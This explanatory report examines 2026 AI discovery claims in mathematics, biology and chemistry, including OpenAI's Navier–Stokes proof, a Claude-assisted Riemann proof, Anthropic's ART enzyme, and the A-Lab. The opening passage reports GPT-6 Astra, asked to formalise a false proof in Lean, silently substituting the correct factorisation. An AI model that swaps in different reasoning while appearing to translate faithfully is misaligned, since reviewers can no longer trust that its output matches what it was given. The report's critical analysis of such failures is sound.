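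A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression equals 1. Asked to translate this argument into Lean, Astra instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem.

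This can happen whenever the only test of success is that the code compiles. The AI system revises its Lean proof until it compiles, and nothing in that process rewards keeping the original reasoning. If that reasoning is faulty, the system has to replace it.

### What OpenAI set out to prove

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the solution to each problem since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before.

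The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the fluid's acceleration. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

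The official problem allows four answers, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Smooth flows stay smooth forever |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Smooth flows stay smooth forever |
| C | Unbounded | Smooth force allowed | A flow can break down |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Smooth force allowed | A flow can break down |

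OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports proofs of statements C and D of the problem. In its solution, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite.

Statements A and C can both be true, because a fluid might break down only when a force pushes it. OpenAI's proof therefore solves the problem as written but doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one. Scientific American noted that some mathematicians may feel the problem has been solved only through a loophole.

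The problem is still hard when a force is allowed. It is easy to write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too, which is not allowed. A much simpler equation, du/dt = u² + f, shows the difficulty. If u = 2/(1 − t), then u becomes infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.99, du/dt is 20,000 and u² is 40,000, so the force f has to be −20,000, and its size grows without limit as t approaches 1. If u = 1/(1 − t), then u also becomes infinite at t = 1, but du/dt and u² are both 10,000 at t = 0.99 and equal at every earlier time, so no force is needed. For the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI's agents had to find a flow whose enormous terms cancel precisely enough everywhere in space to leave a smooth force.

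Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the general approach. According to Quanta Magazine, they built singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, but the combined force was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. The agents had to overcome this last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

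### Ten thousand agents and the people who directed them

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It used an unreleased model that had been in training since 28 August. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff assigned statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and gave further groups the other unsolved Millennium problems and some easier questions.

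One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had proved that an Euler flow can break down without outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

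The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

The 88 hours understate the amount of work because many agents ran at once. Running 10,000 agents the whole time would have amounted to 100 years of combined work, but the real total was lower because the effort began with far fewer. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing for the solution cost $6 million to $10 million, based on what OpenAI charges for its best public model.

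In OpenAI's account, people didn't supply any of the mathematical steps, so the agents have a strong claim to the proof itself. But OpenAI's staff chose the problem, decided which results to pursue and moved ideas between groups. They also knew from the rumours that a solution might be within reach, and the agents could read decades of published work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper itself acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. So it would be wrong to say that AI solved the problem alone.

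### A proof that is probably right and hard to read

Few mathematicians think the proof is wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that OpenAI's Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. Bastounis and colleagues, who criticize the written proof's status, also accept that the Lean code proves the theorem.

The written proof is less secure. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the 166-page paper with the Lean code and describe two places where they differ. In the first, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs m + 5. This difference looks harmless because both proofs use similar infinite sums that converge. The terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper and like the fourth power in Lean, and in two dimensions any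 power above 2 is enough. In the second, the paper and the code bound the effect of pressure by different methods and get different bounds.

Neither example shows a mistake in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it contains one. They argue that it needs the same peer review as any other paper. Peer review matters most to a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results, since Lean may have checked only a weaker version of it.

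Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that. Their result applies to a method that must work on every possible text. Mathematicians can still compare one paper with one Lean file, though this is slow.

So far, the proof has taught mathematicians little. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Many mathematicians consider this a major shortcoming because they wanted a solution mainly for the new methods it would bring. Buckmaster, who is involved in the dispute described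 below, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, said the episode could have shown how well people and AI can work together but had become a messy battle. OpenAI responded ten days later by setting up an independent advisory group to help it review and share new results. Martin Hairer, who also signed the statement, is a member of the group. The group has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new mathematics.

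### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and kept drafts in Codex. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that an Euler flow can break down under an outside force. They published it just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

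Buckmaster says that OpenAI started work only after learning of their progress. He asked OpenAI whether its model had access to their Codex sessions or had been trained on them. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data but did not answer the question about training. He said at the time that he was making no accusation, but later told NPR that circumstantial evidence suggested OpenAI knew much more about their work than it admitted. He also says that OpenAI offered to make him an author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge.

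OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and says it later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says it contacted them after finishing its own proof, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. It says it then learned that they had solved the forced Euler problem, for which it gives them full credit.

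OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Within days, it said it had investigated and ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, including through training. La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* reports that this second statement covered prompts from the two months before the announcement, but the collaboration had lasted much longer.

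The proofs alone don't establish whether OpenAI's model copied the pair's work. Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, according to Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. To determine whether copying occurred, an outside investigator would need OpenAI's training records and the agents' logs. Later that month, Anthropic faced a similar priority dispute about an enzyme.

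The race also made the published mathematics worse. Buckmaster called one of the pair's three papers "AI slop" and apologised for it, and said OpenAI's plans had forced them to publish early.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a Navier–Stokes flow can break down with no outside force. If it is right, it answers the question that OpenAI's proof left open. But according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the two had not yet released a file of numerical data that outsiders needed to check a key step.

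### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs for which the function equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood. The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread.

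Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, so in practice the proof's correctness depends on computer checks.

Those checks were unusually thorough. A day after the announcement, two organisations certified both the statement and the proof. One was Lean's developer, the Lean Focused Research Organization, and the other was the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library of mathematics that Lean users share. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's version of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That match addressed the risk of proving the wrong statement.

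The organisations then ran the proof through several independent checkers, in case one had a bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false result. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

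The evidence of correctness is therefore stronger than for most theorems of this size, and the result is certainly important. Claude's independence was more limited. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admits he isn't yet an expert in those steps and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Mathematicians have a hard-to-read paper for Navier–Stokes, but they had no full written proof of the Riemann hypothesis when the organisations certified it.

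### Where the prizes stand

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either problem. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's claim, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's evaluation would be deliberately unhurried. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print in a qualifying publication for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize money.

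The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) describes the Riemann proof as "found and formally verified", but the institute expects that people will have to work hard to understand it. The institute says the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. Lean can establish correctness very quickly, but acceptance depends on mathematicians working through the arguments, and the institute gives no date for a decision. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from a "pre-AI era".

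### How often the systems fail

OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes is more informative than most discovery claims because it mentions problems the agents didn't solve. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," its researcher Noam Brown said. But one in six isn't a fair estimate of the system's success rate, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other five problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (units of text) in total, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

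FrontierMath Erdős gives a better estimate for a slightly older model, because its designers fixed the list of 68 open problems in advance. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) in a run with a fixed budget, and reportedly five (7%) over all attempts. The computing cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved.

Mathematicians hadn't solved any of the 68 problems, so even two solutions are an achievement, and nobody knows how many of the rest any current method could solve. But if a company announced only the two solutions, readers wouldn't learn about the 66 failures. A low success rate does little harm in mathematics as long as a checker can reject the failures.

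The rates can't be applied directly to the Navier–Stokes system, which used a stronger model and spent millions of dollars on a single problem.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. The manuscripts with Lean proofs deserve more trust because a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches the claimed result, rather than check the whole argument.

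Novelty is harder to establish for hundreds of results than for one. Specialists would have known whether Navier–Stokes was still open without searching the literature. Many of the 722 results concern much less famous questions, and some of those could already have been solved, as the ten Erdős problems had been. If one specialist spent a week checking each manuscript against earlier work, checking them all would take about 14 years.

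The claims also vary in importance, which can change quickly. One manuscript gives a new region in which the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. Alpöge's proof, six weeks later, implies that all the zeros lie on Riemann's line except those already understood, which makes any such region much less interesting. Another manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem.

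The number 722 also doesn't give the model's success rate, which depends on how many problems it attempted. Solving 722 problems would be a success rate of 72% if the model attempted 1,000, but less than 4% if it attempted 20,000. The manuscripts could be equally valuable to mathematicians in either case, but a researcher deciding whether to give the model a new problem would need to know roughly how often it succeeds.

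## Discovery claims in biology, chemistry and materials science

Computers checked Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean within about a day, but a new enzyme or material has to be tested by experiment. Someone has to make it, measure it and rule out other explanations for the measurement. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes sessions in which Claude designed new proteins in 24 or 48 hours, but notes that testing such designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

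Laboratory tests can also give wrong results. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 drug candidates, of which ten work. A test that detects 90% of the working ones and wrongly passes 5% of the others will pass nine good candidates and about 50 bad ones. Only about 15% of the candidates that pass will work, so researchers need a second, different test before they can trust any of them.

A correct observation may still be far from useful. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. They later worked out that bacteria use it as a defence against viruses, and then turned it into a tool for editing genes. An agent that finds a similar pattern has completed only the first of these steps.

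### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from earlier computer calculations. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and other software identified the products from X-ray measurements.

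A few months later, a group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024).

One error concerned the arrangement of atoms. The calculations predicted ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions, but in many real materials two similar metals share positions at random. Chemists already knew of disordered compounds with the same ingredients as many of the A-Lab's targets, and the reanalysis concluded that the robots had probably made those instead.

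X-rays can distinguish the two cases. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly at an angle θ, where

λ = 2d sin θ

If layers of metals A and B alternate 2 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the pattern repeats every 4 ångströms. If the metals are mixed at random, every layer is the same on average, and the pattern repeats every 2 ångströms. At a typical X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, both crystals give a peak at θ = 22.6°, but the ordered one also gives a peak at 11.1°. If the 11.1° peak is missing, the sample is probably disordered.

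The extra peaks can be weak, so the analysis has to be careful. Chemists calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjust the structure until that pattern matches the measured one. The reanalysis found that the A-Lab's software had accepted poor matches and that automated fitting of this kind was not yet reliable.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could have done a better analysis and that the aim had been to show what an automated laboratory could do. The robots did mix and heat powders without help for 17 days, but that does not support the claim of 41 new compounds, which depended on identifying the products correctly. If the reanalysis is right, the claim fails on both correctness and novelty, and automation made the problem worse because no chemist looked closely at each result before the software counted it as a success.

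Newer models may read instrument data better than the A-Lab's software, which was not a language-model agent. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw files for one routine sample, and Claude measured its purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. In another measurement of the same sample, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared after a chemical test, then checked its work and found that only two had. These results are encouraging, but the laboratory had already analysed the sample, whereas the A-Lab had the harder task of identifying products that nobody had examined before.

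### A repeat array beside a known enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced its own biological discovery. Its agents had searched genetic databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists use reverse transcriptases in many laboratory methods, and bacteria use some to fight viruses.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search reported in Anthropic's preprint. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 searched 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search took 949 agent sessions, though most news reports describe these as 950 agents. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes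 and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

One report described an enzyme from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*. Anthropic bases its claim of novelty on a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short DNA sequence, both found beside the enzyme's gene. The company named the whole arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

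The agents' instructions did not mention repeats. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech report on the preprint, describes how the discovery happened. A supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of enzymes. That agent loaded the DNA as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern by eye. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the pattern with known systems and searched the literature.

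In Anthropic's own report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that standard software sorts genetic sequences by features researchers choose in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to include. Experts can spot these by reading the sequences, but they can't read billions of them.

### What the experiments have shown

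The array exists, and there is good evidence that it has a function. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that cells copy it into separate short RNAs. In published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, and a virus would be unlikely to make so much of a useless molecule.

But nobody knows what ART does. Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on the short RNAs. The comparison with CRISPR is loose. ART has none of the *cas* genes found beside CRISPR arrays, and SMARTmania reports that the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, versus about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic defends the comparison on the grounds that only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, and all of them can cut, copy or insert DNA. That resemblance is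 a reason to investigate ART, but not evidence that it can do any of those things.

Some of the publicity went beyond the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results "very interesting" but says they don't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing who read the preprint before its release, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. Both judgements fit the data. ART may become important, but its importance hasn't been shown yet.

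### Ten more searches missed the array

Anthropic's team ran the whole search ten more times. According to SMARTmania, the agents almost always found the same group of enzymes, but they missed the array every time because they never read the DNA preceding the genes. The strongest models recognised the array in at least 90% of trials when the team gave them the sequence directly.

To find the array, an agent must reach the enzyme family, then read the neighbouring DNA, and then recognise the pattern. The chance of success is the product of the chances of these three steps. An agent's chance of reaching the family is close to 1, and its chance of recognising the pattern once it has read the DNA is at least 0.9. But no agent read the neighbouring DNA in any of ten reruns, so nearly all the unreliability comes from that optional step.

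The original search shouldn't count towards the success rate, because Anthropic would have had no array to look for in the reruns if that search had found nothing. All ten reruns missed the array, but the true chance of finding it in each search could still be nearly one in four, or it could be one in a thousand. Even with a one-in-four chance, ten searches in a row would all miss it about 6% of the time.

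If each search had a 5% chance of finding the array, a laboratory would need 45 searches for a 90% chance of finding it. At the original rate, those searches would use nearly 10 billion tokens and produce about 850 reports for experts to read. No computer check can filter out the bad reports, so a person has to decide which ones deserve weeks of laboratory work.

Anthropic could now tell its agents to always read the DNA around an unusual enzyme, and they would probably find the array most of the time. In a post on Anthropic's website, Luebbert describes a similar improvement in agents her team asked to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough until the team gave them a tool made for the job, which raised their accuracy to nearly 100%. However, Anthropic learned which step to add from the one search that succeeded, and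 finding the next unusual system may require a different step that nobody has thought to add.

The reruns show that an organisation can't assume a second search would repeat the first one's success, or that a search that finds nothing has covered the data properly. They don't make the original finding any less real. They also don't measure how often a search finds something else of interest, since a run that missed ART could have turned up a different system.

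### Mestre's earlier work

A few days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022. In 2023, ReNegade Therapeutics, a company he had advised, filed a patent that covered these enzymes among others and named him as a co-inventor. He says his group identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before the announcement but had not yet published the work.

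Mestre had also used Claude regularly for the last three of those years. He gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, which his group called jumbotrons. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other material that seemed to confirm Claude's extensive involvement in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Francisco, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew about them.

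Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished. The patent filing doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the enzymes, which Anthropic accepts were known. ART therefore appears to have been unpublished but already discovered, and Anthropic's claim to have found it first is doubtful.

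Whether Mestre's work helped Claude find the array is a separate question. He told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, but he thinks the search probably involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He pointed out that the systems are rare, that their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, and that the agents analysed the same 2022 experiment as his group had.

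The ten reruns are weak evidence against Claude having learned about the array from Mestre's drafts. If it had learned the array's location, the agents would have had a reason to look there, but none did. Yoon and colleagues also report that session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while it read the DNA, and they trace this to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA in general. Neither point is conclusive, because a model can be trained on information and seldom use it. Outsiders would need the training records and the full prompts to settle the question, much as in the dispute over Navier–Stokes.

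### How independent the agents were

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude "autonomously discovered" ART with only high-level direction from scientists. This seems fair for the search itself, since people didn't tell the agents to look for repeats and the agents worked for most of a day without help.

But people did substantial work before and after the search. Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme, supplied five examples and told the agents to look for undescribed partner genes. People reviewed the agents' reports, and Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* confirms that human scientists did all the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that its lead author used to work for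 Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

Expert direction probably made the search much more likely to succeed. A less experienced team might have chosen a less interesting family of enzymes or failed to see which report mattered. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real change in how agents work, because these agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data. An agent made the key observation within a project that people designed and completed.

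### A chemical reaction found in a month

A project by Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one came closer to a finished result, according to the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, which relies on the company's own account. The team combined Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's platform for planning and running experiments. They asked the combined system to find a way to remove one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that the parts on either side would join through a carbon-carbon bond. Chemists need the resulting compounds to make drugs.

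| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 October | The team sets the goal |
| Three days later | Gemini and Maria have proposed a reaction |
| 12 October | The system plans 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists correct the plan |
| Next | The first round mostly fails |
| Next | A revised round gives the product in 37 of 96 trials |
| By 1 November | The team confirms that the reaction works on a wide range of starting materials |

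The first round failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible in most of the experiments. Neither the chemists nor the AI system had noticed this during planning. One experiment that happened to leave out the problem ingredient worked. The chemists then designed the second round with Gemini and Maria, replacing the ingredient and changing the conditions.

The 96 trials were variations on a single idea, so the 37 successes (39%) don't measure how often the system's ideas are right. Chemists run many variations because they don't know which conditions will work. The reaction then worked on other starting materials, which is more informative than the success rate. In one late test, chemists ran seven reactions in the same vessel and six succeeded.

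The evidence that the reaction works is therefore fairly good, though it would be stronger if another laboratory had repeated it. Establishing that the reaction is new requires searching a very large chemical literature, and the AI system was unreliable at this because it invented facts when it analysed papers. The reaction's importance will depend on whether other chemists adopt it. The AI system was not fully independent, since people set the goal, corrected the plan and helped to rescue the project after the first round. The researchers think it is too early to give AI full control of experiments.

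The system planned 384 experiments in half an hour, but the team needed almost three more weeks to run, repair and confirm them.

### Proteins tested by outside laboratories

Anthropic's protein project has some of the best validation of any positive case, because two outside companies made and tested the designs. The task was to design small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target protein, an early step in making some drugs. The models Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 submitted 1,320 designs for 15 targets. Of the designs, 354 (27%) bound to their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked.

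This project avoids the main weakness of most discovery claims because Anthropic published the number of failures. None of the 90 designs for one target, a large bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to bind. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. Mythos Preview, generally the stronger model, did not, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the laboratory results were inconclusive.

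People wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, chose the targets and gave Claude up to 12,500 hours on a powerful graphics processor for each multi-target session. After that, they only approved access requests and kept the computers running. Claude made its designs with specialist models that other researchers had built, so part of the credit belongs to those tools.

Anthropic compares Claude's success rates of 23% to 35% with the 10% to 15% typical of such projects. The comparison is only suggestive, because the other projects had different targets and budgets. A fair test would give human experts the same targets, tools and computing time. On RBX1, a protein from a public competition, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked in one setup, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' entries, but the competitors probably varied a lot in skill and resources.

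Adaptyv, one of the two testing companies, has also described the results as expert-level. It sells laboratory testing to people who use AI to design proteins, so its opinion carries less weight than its measurements. Adaptyv and Anthropic have released the designs and the laboratory data, so others can check them.

The designs are correct in the sense that they bind, and Anthropic required Claude to check that each one was original. Their importance is modest so far because, as Anthropic acknowledges, binding is only the first step towards a drug. A protein that binds well must also be safe, stable and effective in the body.

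### Co-scientist, Robin and Kosmos

Three earlier systems from 2025 also produced results that people could test, with different kinds of validation.

Google's AI co-scientist uses several agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In its best-known test, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), microbiologists at Imperial College London asked it how one type of mobile DNA spreads between species of bacteria. They already had an unpublished answer from years of work: the DNA takes tails from different viruses and uses them to enter different bacteria. The system ranked this explanation first after two days.

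The answer was correct but, by design, not new. New Scientist later reported that the system had also received a 2023 paper in which the same team described how the DNA steals viral tails, so the final hypothesis was a much smaller step than the headlines suggested. In other tests, specialists chose drugs from the system's suggestions, and some slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This is new evidence about those drugs, but many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

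FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built Robin to cover more of the process. The developers asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed drugs and experiments, and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. It selected ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil made cells from the retina better at clearing debris, a process that may matter in the disease.

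The result in cells seems sound, but it doesn't show that the drug would help a patient. The finding is also only partly new, because researchers had already suggested drugs of the same class for macular degeneration. Robin did the reading and analysis with considerable independence, but people chose the disease and carried out every experiment.

Kosmos, a later system from FutureHouse's commercial offshoot, Edison Scientific, works for up to 12 hours on a dataset and a question that people give it, then writes a report that links each statement to code or a published paper. The paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) is unusual because it includes an audit, in which independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports.

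| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines results | 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 102 | 79.4% |

The overall accuracy of 79.4% is less useful than the breakdown by type of statement, because a discovery is usually an interpretation, and only 57.9% of interpretations were accurate. That figure is uncertain, since the scientists checked only 19. A reader also can't accept a report's main conclusion on the basis of overall accuracy, because the conclusion may depend on several statements. If it needed two analyses, one claim from the literature and one interpretation to be right, and errors were independent, all four would be right only about 35% of the time (0.855² × 0.821 × 0.579).

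Mitchener and colleagues also list seven discoveries by Kosmos. In three, Kosmos reproduced findings that researchers had already made but that it had not seen, which is good evidence of correctness but not of novelty. They present the other four as new. Kosmos made those by analysing existing data, so most still need laboratory experiments to show whether a statistical pattern reflects a real cause.

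### The withdrawn MIT paper

These cases each concern what one system found. A November 2024 preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, appeared to answer the broader question of how much AI speeds up discovery in a working laboratory. Its author, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, was an economics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The preprint described a company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, one group at a time in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

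Well-known economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it widely. It seemed to have the comparison group, large sample and count of results over time that individual discovery claims lack. Then a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned it, and MIT investigated.

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of its research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said the student was no longer at the university. It did not publish the details of its investigation, citing student privacy.

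The paper's statistical methods could not protect readers from this, because their results are only as reliable as the data. Readers had no access to the company's records and could not even confirm which company it was. By contrast, a skeptic can check the A-Lab's compounds by examining its X-ray patterns, and Claude's proteins by making them again.

The withdrawal removes what had looked like the best evidence of how much AI helps materials scientists, though it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. Quoting the 44% figure is no longer justified.

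## AI companies' measurements of their own research automation

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. The figures come from internal code, messages and computing records, so outsiders could not have produced them. But both companies sell the models they are measuring. Anthropic was also preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

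In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic that drew on the company's internal data. It covers only one company at one time, so it is a check on the companies' figures but cannot yet replace them. The table lists the main figures and who or what judged them.

| Company | Measure | Figure in 2026 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May) | Software that attributes lines of code |
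| Anthropic | Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August) | Claude models |
| Anthropic | Speed-up of a small training program | 52-fold (April) | Timer and correctness checks |
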